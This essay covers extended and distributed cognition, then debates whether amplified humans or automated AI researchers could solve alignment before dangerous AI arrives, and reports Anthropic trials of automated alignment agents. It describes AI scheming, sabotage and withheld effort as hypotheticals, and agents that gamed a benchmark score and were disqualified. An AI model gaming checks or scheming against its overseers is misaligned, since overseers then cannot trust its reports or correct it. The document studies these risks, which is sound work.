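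Adams and Aizawa propose that a process counts as thinking only if it involves some content that does not depend on social convention. The words in Otto's notebook have meaning only because people agree on it, while the activity in Inga's brain has meaning without any such agreement. Clark objected that people can think with pictures of overlapping circles, whose meaning is a convention. Adams and Aizawa replied that convention gives meaning to circles on paper, but that the image in someone's head may get its meaning in another way.

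Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no settled theory of what counts as thinking, and they rely partly on evidence that brains and devices process information differently. Piredda (2017) explains in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* that they accept that extended thinking is logically possible and deny only that it actually happens. But some of their evidence is now out of date. They pointed out that brains could handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while consumer electronics could not, but machines now do all three. Adams and Aizawa could still answer that machines do these things by different principles, but they can no longer infer that difference from machines' inability to do them.

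LLMs also make the test of content harder to apply. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) surveyed the main philosophical theories of how an internal state represents something in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, and argued that LLMs satisfy key conditions in them. If an LLM does have such states, it may pass a test that a notebook fails. But a device with beliefs of its own might be better described as a second thinker than as part of the first. Clark and Chalmers allowed that one person's beliefs could partly consist of another's, as when a husband relies on his wife to remember names, so they could accept an LLM as an extension even if it had its own beliefs.

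In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), Rupert objects that the extended mind explains nothing that embedded cognition can't. Embedded cognition is the more cautious view that thinking happens inside the person but depends heavily on outside support. A historian needs to know about the German economy of the 1920s to understand the invasion of Poland, but the economy was not part of the invasion. Psychologists may likewise need to study Otto's notebook to understand how he copes, but they don't have to count it as part of his mind.

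Rupert's best example is a telephone directory service. Otto can always ring it, gets the number easily, and trusts the operator. If constant use, easy access and automatic trust were enough for belief, he would already have a correct belief about the number of everyone in the directory, which is absurd. Requiring that Otto once consciously accepted the information removes the absurdity, but it gives special importance to what goes on in his head. Rupert thinks this undermines the claim that the boundary between a person and their surroundings doesn't matter.

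LLMs make this problem much worse. A trusting user with no scientific training would already believe the answers to nearly all the graduate science questions that the model can answer. It is more accurate to say that the user can find out the answers. The difference matters because people can use what they already believe to notice a mistake, but not an answer they haven't asked for.

Supporters of the extended mind reply that embedded cognition, the more cautious theory, has drawbacks too. Its explanations of what Otto does must always mention the notebook separately, and it assigns different kinds of belief to two people who act alike. This objection is reasonable for Otto, who can't manage without his notebook. It is weaker for someone who uses an LLM for some jobs and not others, because mentioning the LLM separately is then informative. Embedded cognition therefore seems the better description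 of most present uses of AI. Both theories are compatible with the same test scores, so experiments that only measure performance can't decide between them.

### A ship's crew as a computer

The case for a single system looks stronger when many people share a task. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins studied how the crew of a US Navy ship worked out its position near land. Two sailors on opposite sides of the ship measured the compass directions of landmarks and reported them by telephone to a third, who wrote them in a log. A fourth drew a line through each landmark on the chart, along the reported direction. The ship was on every line, so its position was where the lines crossed.

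Two lines cross unless they are parallel, so two bearings can't reveal a mistake. A third line should pass through the same point, and if it misses, it forms a triangle whose size gives some idea of the error. A one-degree error in the bearing of a lighthouse two nautical miles away moves its line by about 65 metres. The crew repeated this procedure every few minutes, and also predicted where the ship would be next so they could choose good landmarks.

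The sailors who saw the landmarks did not know the ship's position. Another sailor, who had not seen the landmarks, found the position by drawing two lines on a chart, a method that avoided the need for trigonometry. Hutchins argued that the crew and their instruments together computed something that no member computed alone. Psychologists call this approach distributed cognition.

He also described the failure of the main compass as the ship was entering harbour. The crew then had to add several corrections to each bearing by hand. They tried several ways of sharing the arithmetic before settling into a stable routine that nobody had designed as a whole. No member could have described the whole routine, so the improvement was due partly to how the crew worked together.

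This is good evidence that the crew is the right unit for explaining how the ship finds its position. Hutchins went further and, according to Rupert, was willing to say that such a group remembers, perceives, considers hypotheses and shows bias in judging them. Rupert accepts that groups may compute, but doubts that this is a firm basis for deciding whether they have minds. A group can process information very well and still have few goals of its own. The crew's main goal came from outside it, because the captain decided where the ship should go.

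A distributed thinking process can still reach wrong conclusions. Hutchins used computer simulations to show that groups whose members influence each other too strongly from the start can settle on a shared mistake. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) applies distributed cognition to people who develop delusions in conversation with a chatbot, and treats the delusion as spread across the person and the chatbot. The paper adds that this does not imply that chatbots are conscious.

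### When a group contradicts itself

An agent has to keep its beliefs reasonably consistent, because nobody can act on a plan that assumes a bridge is both open and closed. A group can be inconsistent even when every member is consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma. Their standard example, from legal theory, is a court of three judges. The law holds a defendant liable only if a contract forbade an action and the defendant did it.

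| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly. But the majority says that the contract forbade the action, that the defendant did it, and that the defendant is not liable. Together, these findings contradict the law all three judges accept.

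Such contradictions need not be rare. Suppose that each judge independently has an even chance of answering yes to each of the first two questions. Three judges contradict themselves as a group only if one answers yes to both, another only to the first and another only to the second. This happens in 6 of 64 equally likely cases, or about 9%. In a very large court the chance approaches 25%, because a quarter of the time there is a majority for yes on each question, but only about a quarter of the judges answer yes to both. Real judges hear the same evidence and agree more often, but the calculation shows that adding members need not make contradictions less likely.

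In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can accept every consistent set of individual views, give all members equal weight, treat every question in the same way and still always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. A group that wants to be consistent has to give up one of the other conditions.

The court could vote only on the first two questions and deduce the answer to the third. It would then hold the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. Judge B could prevent this by falsely answering that the contract did not forbid the action. Alternatively, the court could vote only on liability. It would then have a verdict but no agreed reason for it, which would make it hard to decide the next case consistently.

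List and Pettit take this as evidence that a group with the right procedures can be an agent. If the court deduces its verdict, it holds a position that most of its members reject, so polling the judges on the verdict would not reveal the court's position. Its procedures do what reasoning does in an individual. A group can score well on many tasks and still contradict itself, so the general factor that psychologists have found in small groups is no substitute for such procedures.

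Most networks of people and machines have no procedure of this kind. Two Wikipedia articles can give different dates for the same battle until somebody happens to compare them. The World team that played Kasparov voted on one move at a time, so it could have begun one plan and continued with another. Most of the consistency in its play probably came from Krush's recommendations. A panel of LLMs that decides by majority vote could accept each step of a proof and still reject the theorem.

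One person working with one LLM avoids the dilemma because the person usually has the final say. But this also means the pair seldom has a view of its own, since its position is whatever the person accepts.

### Networks that wake up

When Vinge wrote that networks might "wake up", he meant more than reaching consistent decisions. He described even a team working through shared software as a "combination organism". He compared the growing Internet to the biologist Lynn Margulis's picture of all life on Earth as a data processor, except that the Internet would run a million times faster and have millions of intelligent people as its parts. He did not say how anyone could tell if it had woken up. Solving problems that no person can solve would be one sign, but that too is evidence of performance.

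Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, describes all the people on Earth, together with the technology that connects them, as an emerging "global brain". In the 1990s he and Johan Bollen proposed that links between web pages should change with use, like connections between neurons. If many readers went from page A to page B, that link would become stronger. If they then went on to page C, the network would add a direct link from A to C. The network could then learn associations that no reader had deliberately added.

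Strengthening popular links could make knowledge easier to find, but it would also strengthen popular mistakes, and the analogy with a brain covers only part of what a brain does. A brain belongs to an animal that has to eat and avoid danger, and these needs determine what is worth learning. The people in a global network have no such shared needs, and many of them want each other to fail. Learned links would therefore make the network a better memory for its users, but they would not make it an agent.

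The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three types of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014) that help describe what such a network could achieve. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance across very general fields far exceeds anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking.

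Collective superintelligence suits work that people can divide. A thousand people can finish a thousand separate day-long checks in one day, while one person would need nearly three years. A single insight may not be divisible in this way. A large group of people who didn't know ergodic theory could not have replaced the one Polymath participant whose comments depended on it. Bostrom thought that closer integration might eventually turn a collective into a single mind, but a network can meet his definition of collective superintelligence without becoming one.

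Most of what Vinge hoped for from the Internet could therefore happen without the network "waking up" as a single entity. If billions of people and AI systems together solved problems that are now far out of reach, they would be a greater intelligence in terms of performance, even if they remained separate individuals.

### Whether a group could be conscious

Neither better performance nor the argument about Otto would show that the network feels anything. Clark and Chalmers allowed that experiences may depend only on what happens inside the head. Otto and Twin Otto walk to different streets, but they presumably feel the same when their notebooks are shut.

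Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls belief and desire "shallow" concepts because they apply largely regardless of how a system works inside, whereas "deep" concepts depend on how it works. If consciousness is a deep concept, a group could have beliefs and aims without having experiences, and nobody could determine whether it has experiences just by watching what it does.

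In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel argued that materialists, who hold that everything is ultimately physical, should take group consciousness seriously. Materialists generally accept that a rabbit is conscious because of how its matter is organised, so he reasoned that they should also accept that aliens with very different bodies could be conscious. He imagined one species whose brain is spread over detachable limbs that signal to each other with light, and another that has millions of insects in its head instead of neurons.

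If being in separate pieces does not rule out consciousness in these aliens, it should not rule it out in a country. People in the United States exchange enormous amounts of information, and the country monitors itself, defends its borders and responds to threats. Schwitzgebel challenged materialists to name something plausibly relevant to consciousness that a rabbit and the aliens have but the United States lacks.

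Some answer that a conscious being can't have other conscious beings as parts. That would exclude countries, but it seems arbitrary. If scientists discovered that the insects in the alien's head could feel, it would be strange to conclude that the alien never felt anything. A materialist can also say that consciousness requires a particular kind of organisation, such as very fast and dense connections, which brains have and countries don't. This answer is promising, but no agreed theory of consciousness specifies how fast or dense the connections must be.

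Schwitzgebel did not claim to know that the United States is conscious. He thought every developed theory of consciousness leads to some conclusion that sounds absurd, and that this might be one of them. His argument gives no special reason to think computers would create such a mind. It applies to the country as a whole, and people could make a similar case for a large country that communicated by post.

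### Limits of the single-system view in practice

People can design or rely on combinations of people and machines without settling these questions, but treating a combination as one mind can hide problems that the people in it need to see.

The connections between people and machines carry far less information than those inside a brain. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a human brain. If each carried only one bit a second, the link would still be about four million times as fast as a person reading. When surgeons cut these fibres to treat severe epilepsy, each half could sometimes respond to things that the other half had not seen. A slow connection is enough to look up an address, so it need not rule out a belief that extends beyond the brain. But a person and a computer that exchange a few dozen bits a second can't share most of what either is doing. Vinge suggested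 that future minds might tell self from others by the bandwidth between them, and by that rule today's users and computers are plainly separate.

The people and machines in a thinking system may also serve different interests. No one gains if Otto's notebook sends him to the wrong street, but a search company may earn money by sending him to an advertiser. An employer may set up an assistant to put the firm's interests ahead of those of the employee using it when the two conflict. Vinge limited his team software to groups with a common project, and warned that in a political meeting it would enforce the power of whoever made its rules.

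Some parts of the system belong to other people, who can change them. An AI company, for example, can replace a model overnight, alter what it will discuss, or close the service. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) applies this to AI and argues that companies and other institutions should justify such disruption in proportion to the harm it does to users' thinking, even if the AI only supports that thinking and is not part of it. The argument is strongest for someone in Otto's position and would be harder to apply to a user whose reliance on the AI harms them. The paper notes that telling useful support from harmful dependence requires evidence.

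Perhaps nobody can inspect the whole of a large combination of people and machines. Hutchins's sailors usually learned the simpler jobs before the harder ones, so the senior members could recognise mistakes in work they had once done themselves. Their chart also lay open on a table. By contrast, one AI service may call another that belongs to a different company, and neither company may let outsiders see how its model works. Schneider (2024), a philosopher who believes that many people are becoming nodes in a global brain, warns that separately owned AI services may organise themselves into "megasystems" that nobody designed or understands. Methods for making a single model safe might then miss a problem that arises only when many models interact, though nobody has measured this danger.

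It can also become unclear who is responsible. Adams and Maher argue that thinking spreads across several parts only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it says and means. A court can do this because it publishes its reasons and a higher court can overturn its verdict. A doctor and an LLM have no such arrangement as a pair. The model can produce an apology for a wrong diagnosis, but it can't pay compensation or lose a licence. Responsibility then has to fall on the doctor, the hospital or the company that supplied the model, and someone has to decide in advance what each is responsible for. If the hospital says only that the system made a mistake, the patient still doesn't know whom to ask for an explanation.

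## The argument that amplified researchers could solve alignment sooner

Some people who fear that advanced AI will escape human control hope that researchers with better tools, or better brains, will learn how to prevent it. This does not require a researcher and a computer to form a single mind. It only requires them to reach sound answers sooner than the researcher would alone. The argument has four premises:

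1. Human thinking is the main limit on alignment research.
2. IA makes that thinking faster or better.
3. IA helps alignment research at least as much as it helps capability research, the work of making AI systems more powerful.
4. The help arrives before anyone builds dangerous AI, meaning AI that could take control from people and would do so.

### What holds alignment research back

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worked on alignment before he began promoting human intelligence enhancement. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), whose title abbreviates "human intelligence amplification" and "existential risk", he argues that the field is short of ideas. Nobody knows how to build a very powerful AI system that reliably does what people intend, or how to persuade nearly everyone not to build such systems for a century.

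That is truer of some alignment research than of the rest. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, distinguishes empirical from conceptual work. Empirical researchers might train a model with a new safety method and test whether its behaviour improves. They need chips and access to models as well as ideas, and if experiments take half their time, faster thinking can at most double their pace. Conceptual work deals with questions that no experiment or formal proof can settle, so thinking makes up much more of it.

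Computers probably help more with the empirical work than with the conceptual work, which depends most on human thought and has no quick, reliable test for rejecting wrong answers. An LLM can offer a philosopher fifty definitions of a safe goal, but the philosopher still has to recognise a good one. Carlsmith notes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

### Muehlhauser's considerations

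Luke Muehlhauser weighed up the argument in 2013, when he led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with AI risk. He mainly had biological methods in mind, but most of his five considerations also apply to computers.

He began with the possibility that alignment needs more capable people than we have. It might take a large team with IQs above 200, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build dangerous AI by trial and error, given a few more decades and a lot of computing power. If IQs followed the usual bell curve that far, only about one person in 76 billion would score above 200, so amplification would be the only way to assemble the team.

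Muehlhauser doubted that alignment was so hard. He guessed that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could solve it in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and were not in a race. If they failed, he thought it would more likely be because they lacked rationality or philosophical skill. He wasn't confident that either improves predictably with IQ above about 140, because he knew too many very intelligent people whose ideas about AI he considered plainly bad.

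One reader replied that Muehlhauser had asked only whether a team could succeed. It also matters how often a team would wrongly believe it had succeeded, since it might not be able to recover from its first serious mistake with a very powerful system. For example, if a safety plan has 20 parts that all have to work, researchers who get each part right 95% of the time would produce a working plan 36% of the time, while those who get each part right 99% of the time would produce one 82% of the time. The same reader thought amplified people would also notice and respond to problems sooner.

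This is a good reply because fewer mistakes could be worth more than extra speed. But it depends on amplification improving judgement, and a tool can also make judgement worse, as it did for the recruiters who became less careful when they had a better AI.

Muehlhauser also considered keeping the technology secret, so that only alignment researchers and perhaps their supporters could use it. He thought this would be very hard, unless the method had a drawback such as a 10% chance of causing cancer. A few people devoted to alignment might accept a risk that most AI researchers would not. Software has no such drawback to deter other users. An AI company can keep a new model to itself for a while, but its capability researchers will want to use it too.

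He also considered that amplification might improve people's judgement about risk, so that more of them took the danger seriously, but he wasn't convinced that this effect would be large. He agreed that amplification might make AI development depend more on the designers' understanding and less on hardware and accumulated knowledge, but doubted that this would change the outcome.

Muehlhauser gave most weight to general acceleration, in which people everywhere would adopt a powerful form of IA, speeding up economic growth and science. Whether that is good depends on whether a faster or a slower world is more likely to solve alignment first, and he reluctantly leaned towards the slower one. He called these his current views and said others at MIRI disagreed with some of them. His first consideration gives one reason to agree with him, because if people can build dangerous AI by trial and error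 with enough computing power, growth helps them by funding more chips and trials.

Another reader suggested that amplified people might improve so quickly that AI never overtook them. A third replied that an AI can begin improving itself once it reaches a fixed level of ability, and that making people smarter does not raise that level. The reply seems right about when the danger starts, though smarter people might still deal with it better.

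### The race in numbers

Suppose that, at today's pace, researchers would solve alignment in 30 years but build dangerous AI in 20. Under these invented figures, amplification would have to help them solve alignment before they build dangerous AI.

| | Alignment solved | Dangerous AI built | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 30 years | 20 years | Dangerous AI, by 10 years |
| Both fields twice as fast | 15 | 10 | Dangerous AI, by 5 |
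| Only alignment twice as fast | 15 | 20 | Alignment, by 5 |
| Both twice as fast, except for 5 years of alignment work | 17.5 | 10 | Dangerous AI, by 7.5 |

Doubling the speed of both fields halves the gap but does not change the order. When dangerous AI arrives, researchers have still done only two-thirds of the alignment work, as they would have without amplification. An equal speed-up would be enough only if alignment were already ahead. If IA makes alignment research *a* times as fast and capability research *c* times as fast, alignment comes first only if 30/*a* is less than 20/*c*, so *a* must be more than 1.5 times *c*.

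In the last row, five of alignment's 30 years can't be sped up. To finish within the ten years that remain, researchers would have to do the other 25 years of work in less than five, more than five times as fast as today. If capability research became four times as fast, dangerous AI would arrive after five years, and no speed-up of the other alignment work would be enough.

Nate Soares of MIRI used a similar model in *A note about differential technological development*. He supposed that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of those years divide into five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 make up four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If a project completes all 900 divisible years of work but brings dangerous AI two years closer, only 24 years remain,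 which is too short for the 25-year pieces, and alignment fails. Soares therefore rejected the common defence that a piece of research is good because it advances alignment more than capabilities.

He expects theoretical work to contain most of the long pieces. In the worst case, a field may have to wait for young researchers who grew up with a half-finished theory and can see past it, as he thinks happened in quantum physics. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains why extra researchers don't always help. Two factories can make twice as many cars as one, but two teams that write the same paper find almost nothing more than one team would.

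Intelligence amplification may shorten a 25-year piece of research more than hiring would, because one person who thinks faster could finish it sooner. It would help much less if the research takes that long because people have to wait for results or for a new generation.

Describing alignment and capability research as a race also ignores the connection between them. Some researchers think they can learn little about the safety of advanced systems until they have fairly advanced systems to study. If so, part of the alignment work can't start until capability research is well under way, and time for alignment research will be more useful just before systems become dangerous than it is now.

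### Which field gains more

Benson-Tilsen's main reason for expecting more intelligence to favour alignment is that people trying to build powerful AI can fail many times and learn from each attempt, while people trying to make it safe may not survive their first failure. The second group therefore has to understand the problem in advance, which takes more thought than trial and error. He also expects more intelligent people, including those who lead capability research, to see the danger more clearly, and their warnings to be harder to dismiss.

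In *HIA and X-risk part 2* he collected the arguments on the other side, though he does not believe all of them. Capability researchers can run many experiments and tell quickly which ones worked. A new training method often combines with existing designs and data, so one idea leads to others. Alignment researchers more often learn that a whole class of solutions won't work. That is useful, but newcomers have to master each such result before they know where to look. Alignment may also depend more on patience, humility and suspicion of one's own ideas, which IQ tests don't measure well. Money and status also draw able people towards capability research.

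A reader of the same essay added that millions of people already have IQs above 145, and that almost none of them are doing anything about the risk from AI. This counts against the hope that intelligence alone makes people act on it. It is weak evidence about whether intelligent people would be good at alignment research, because someone can be good at solving a problem and still have no reason to work on it.

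By default, IA through computers probably helps capability research more than alignment research, because capability results are easier to test. The tool is also a product of capability research. A better LLM is itself a step towards more powerful AI, unlike a better gene-selection method.

### Enhancing people biologically

Benson-Tilsen's own argument is mainly about biology. He uses "strong amplification" to mean a gain of perhaps 30 to 50 IQ points, and he thinks the most feasible method is reprogenetics, choosing or editing the genes of future children. He assumes everyone would have access to it, so he can't rely on giving it only to people who would use it well.

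He offers a quick argument called the reversal test. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were the best one, so a higher level would probably reduce the risk. One of his own counter-arguments is that today's level may be best for a reason. Laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, and a sudden change could weaken society's ability to control dangerous technology.

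He also argues that more capable people would cure diseases and create wealth, which would weaken one of the main reasons for building powerful AI. He doesn't expect this effect to be very large, because many developers presumably also want money or power.

The obvious difficulty is time. A reader of *New cause area* (2026), an essay that recommends funding this work, pointed out that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. In *FAQ* (2026), Benson-Tilsen accepts that reprogenetics will be almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within 15 years. By AGI he means a system that can improve itself and is likely to take over the world soon afterwards. But he argues that nobody should be very confident AGI will come that soon, and that help is worth having even if it probably comes too late.

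In his calculation, AGI has a fixed chance of arriving each year if it has not arrived already. He compares a world that finds a lasting solution after 40 years with one that takes 50.

| Chance of AGI each year | Chance of no AGI after 25 years | Risk avoided by a solution at 40 years instead of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 7% | 1 percentage point |

The last column is the chance that AGI arrives between year 40 and year 50. At 5% a year, for example, it is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.05. At 10% a year it is about one percentage point, which is still a large gain if the risk is human extinction. But the calculation assumes that enhanced people would certainly find the solution and would not bring AGI closer. If they had a one in five chance of finding it, the gain at 10% a year would fall to 0.2 points, and even a slight acceleration of AGI could cancel that.

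Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen expects developing a method to take decades without a very large investment, because no known method is likely to work and each experiment would take months or years.

Computers have a clear advantage here because researchers can use them now. In the race above, suppose IA speeds up only alignment research, doubling its pace after a delay. Alignment then comes first only if the delay is shorter than ten years. A good LLM could meet that deadline, but an enhanced newborn would still be a child when it passed.

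### Steering a language model closely

*Cyborgism* (2023) proposed a way to use LLMs for alignment research without making dangerous AI more likely. It starts from base models, which developers have trained only to predict how a text continues and not yet turned into obedient assistants. A base model wanders off the subject, contradicts itself and has no steady aim. Developers usually treat these traits as faults and train them away. *Cyborgism* argues that this training adds what an LLM still needs to become a dangerous independent agent, such as persistence towards a goal and an accurate understanding of the real situation. A person can supply those qualities instead.

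The main example is Loom, a program that displays text as a branching tree. The user writes an opening, and a language model produces several continuations. The user follows the promising ones, discards the rest, and can return to any earlier point. With practice, the user learns what kind of text different openings tend to produce. The model's erratic output becomes an advantage, because a researcher who needs one original idea can keep only the best of a hundred continuations.

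The proposal's supporters thought it would favour alignment for two reasons. It would let researchers get more out of existing models without making those models more like agents. They also saw alignment research as more verbal and philosophical than capability research, so tools for exploring ideas in words might suit it better. They thought that relying instead on AI to replace researchers would leave little time, because an assistant good enough to do that would arrive only shortly before AI that could escape control.

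They listed three ways the plan could fail:

- It might not work well enough to matter. Most of the evidence was anecdotal.
- It might advance capabilities directly, because the easiest way to make a tool more useful is often to let it pursue a goal. Their example was a missile. Better fins and sights improve its aim up to a point, but a computer that steers it towards the target improves it much more. Developers would also be tempted to record how people steer the model and then train a system to do the steering.
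- Capability researchers might adopt the same tools. The supporters considered this the weakest part of the plan. They could avoid public demonstrations or restrict access, but the better the tools worked, the harder they would be to contain.

The plan also requires the human to be the only one steering, which is hard to verify. A person who chooses one of eight continuations selects three bits. At one bit per character, a 200-word continuation contains roughly 1,000 bits, and the model selects nearly all of them. The person may still set the direction with three bits, as Ashby's engineer did with one. But if all eight continuations share a bias, choosing among them won't remove it.

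Reading time is a second limit, since a hundred such continuations take an hour and 40 minutes to read. That may be worthwhile if one contains a valuable idea, but having to read them rules out the huge speed-up that people hope for from independent AI agents.

The case for leaving models as they are is much weaker than it was in 2023, because developers have turned them into agents anyway. An alignment researcher who refuses to use an agent no longer does much to delay the next one. Keeping a person in close control still makes sense wherever the person's judgement improves the result. *Cyborg periods* suggests that each field will pass through a time when teams of people and AI outperform either alone, and that these periods could be pivotal even if they are brief. Chess had such a period, and if alignment research has one, it may be the best time to solve the problems that people need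 to understand for themselves.

### Delegating to automated researchers

The main rival plan is to build an automated alignment researcher (AAR), an AI agent that proposes, runs and assesses alignment experiments by itself. In July 2023 OpenAI formed a "superalignment" team to build a system that could do this work about as well as a person, and then run it on a large scale. The company gave itself four years and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both team leaders had left, but the idea remained influential.

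Carlsmith argues that building an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could certainly do that research. Building the research AI is probably much easier, so people could build it first and use it to help solve the rest of the problem. He adds that nobody expects people to write a superintelligence by hand, so it would be odd if alignment were the one part of AI research they had to do unaided.

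His other reason is speed. Suppose AI makes capability research ten times as fast, so that dangerous AI is two years away instead of 20. Alignment research would then have to become more than 15 times as fast to finish first. Nobody could read every important result and keep up with that pace, so if capability research is automated and alignment research is not, alignment research will almost certainly finish too late.

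The plan fails if people can't tell good research from bad. When researchers judge a colleague's paper, they also know something about how the colleague works and whether they can expect an honest effort. They know less about what an AI system is trying to do. It might find a way to satisfy the test without solving the problem, or tell its users what they want to hear. It might also be scheming, which means pretending to cooperate while it seeks power, and could then sabotage the research or hold back its best work. In 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of that time were scheming, but he did not rule it out for later ones.

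He would start by automating empirical work, where experiments expose many bad ideas, and use the results to build better ways of checking conceptual work. This order is sensible, but it leaves the hardest judgements until last, when the systems are most powerful and there may be the least time to make them.

Amplification and delegation overlap here, because the people who check an automated researcher need tools that help them find its mistakes. A person who steers a model closely for a year may also learn to recognise some of those mistakes. Delegation saves time only on work that people can check faster than they could do it. Otherwise, they have to trust the system or do the work themselves.

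### Slowing capability research

A third option is to slow down capability research. In the example, at today's pace, alignment comes first if people stop capability research for more than ten years. If IA has doubled the speed of both fields, a pause of just over five years is enough, or seven and a half if five years of alignment work can't be sped up. IA that helps both fields equally can't make alignment come first by itself, but it lets researchers do more alignment work in each year of a pause.

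A partial slowdown could also be enough. If both fields have doubled in speed and new rules then halve the pace of capability research, dangerous AI is 20 years away again while alignment needs only 15.

MIRI's *The Problem* makes the most urgent case for needing more time. It says MIRI's researchers would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, and they expect a catastrophe if anyone builds it this decade. If Muehlhauser's earlier guess that unamplified researchers would need 50 to 150 years to solve alignment is anywhere near right, most of the work would still be undone when such AI arrived.

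In 2026 even the leading arguments for biological enhancement put slowing AI first. *New cause area* calls a pause or slowdown the top priority and the main plausible hope if AGI is close. Benson-Tilsen agrees in his *FAQ*, but asks what people would do with the pause, since it only postpones dangerous AI if nobody makes progress on a lasting solution. A pause would also be incomplete, because governments can find and regulate large data centres but would struggle to stop theorists who need only ordinary computers. Those theorists may make the discoveries that matter most in the long run.

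Carlsmith doubts that the world will manage a long pause, so he thinks people should try very hard to make automated alignment research work. He still considers restraint extremely important, because doing all of that research during a sudden acceleration would be very dangerous. Someone who expects capability research to speed up tenfold and no government to intervene has little choice but to delegate that work to AI. With 20 years or a lasting pause, researchers could rely much more on people who understand each step.

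Some restraint is necessary even if alignment research finishes first. A safe design may cost more or perform worse than an unsafe one, and a developer afraid of falling behind can decide not to use the safe one.

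## What has been measured in alignment research and oversight

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can do alignment research and whether people can find mistakes in AI outputs, mostly on tasks that have an automatic score or a known answer.

### Nine agents on a scored problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a trial of automated alignment researchers (AARs) by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. They gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem that imitates people supervising an AI more capable than they are. A small language model, the teacher, labels training examples and makes some mistakes. A larger model, the student, learns from these labels. The agents had to find a training method that makes the student much better than its teacher.

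The score is the share of a performance gap that the method recovers:

(student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher).

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the student to 65% recovers a quarter of the gap.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23%. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They recovered 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

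The comparison favored the agents. Together they worked for 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would have worked 112. The people tuned existing methods, but the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the 97% partly reflects picking whatever scored best on that particular test.

The researchers tried the agents' methods on other tasks. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, where it gained half a point, which could easily be noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues list it at 78% and another at 93%, so the best ideas may still be untested at that scale. The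 researchers suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too simple. They also warn that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with. Some agents gamed the score instead of solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would choose a method, describe it in writing before seeing any result, and then use it to train a small open model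 for about half an hour. The rules forbade copying good behaviour from a stronger model.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. A method closed some share of the gap to a perfect result on each benchmark, and its score was the geometric mean of those shares. A hypothetical method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero, so an agent can't do well by concentrating on the easy ones.

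Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The models may have lost some ability in return. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following detailed instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, but noise alone would rarely move all ten scores in the same direction.

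In one trial, agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is reading, with a single benchmark as their target. Their method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. The agents' success in the main study therefore depended on people, who had assembled several different benchmarks for each failure and inspected examples from them by hand.

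A higher score did not always mean a safer model either. Chen and colleagues ranked the methods for two of the failures and tested some of those methods in simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. Mid-ranked methods made the models much safer than the worst methods did, but the top-ranked methods did little or no better than the mid-ranked ones. They tested only four methods per failure, so this result is only suggestive.

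They also tested a case closer to real use, in which the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. But the result was measured on the same kind of simulated conversation that Sonnet 5 had optimized for throughout the search, so it lacks the independent test that the main experiments had.

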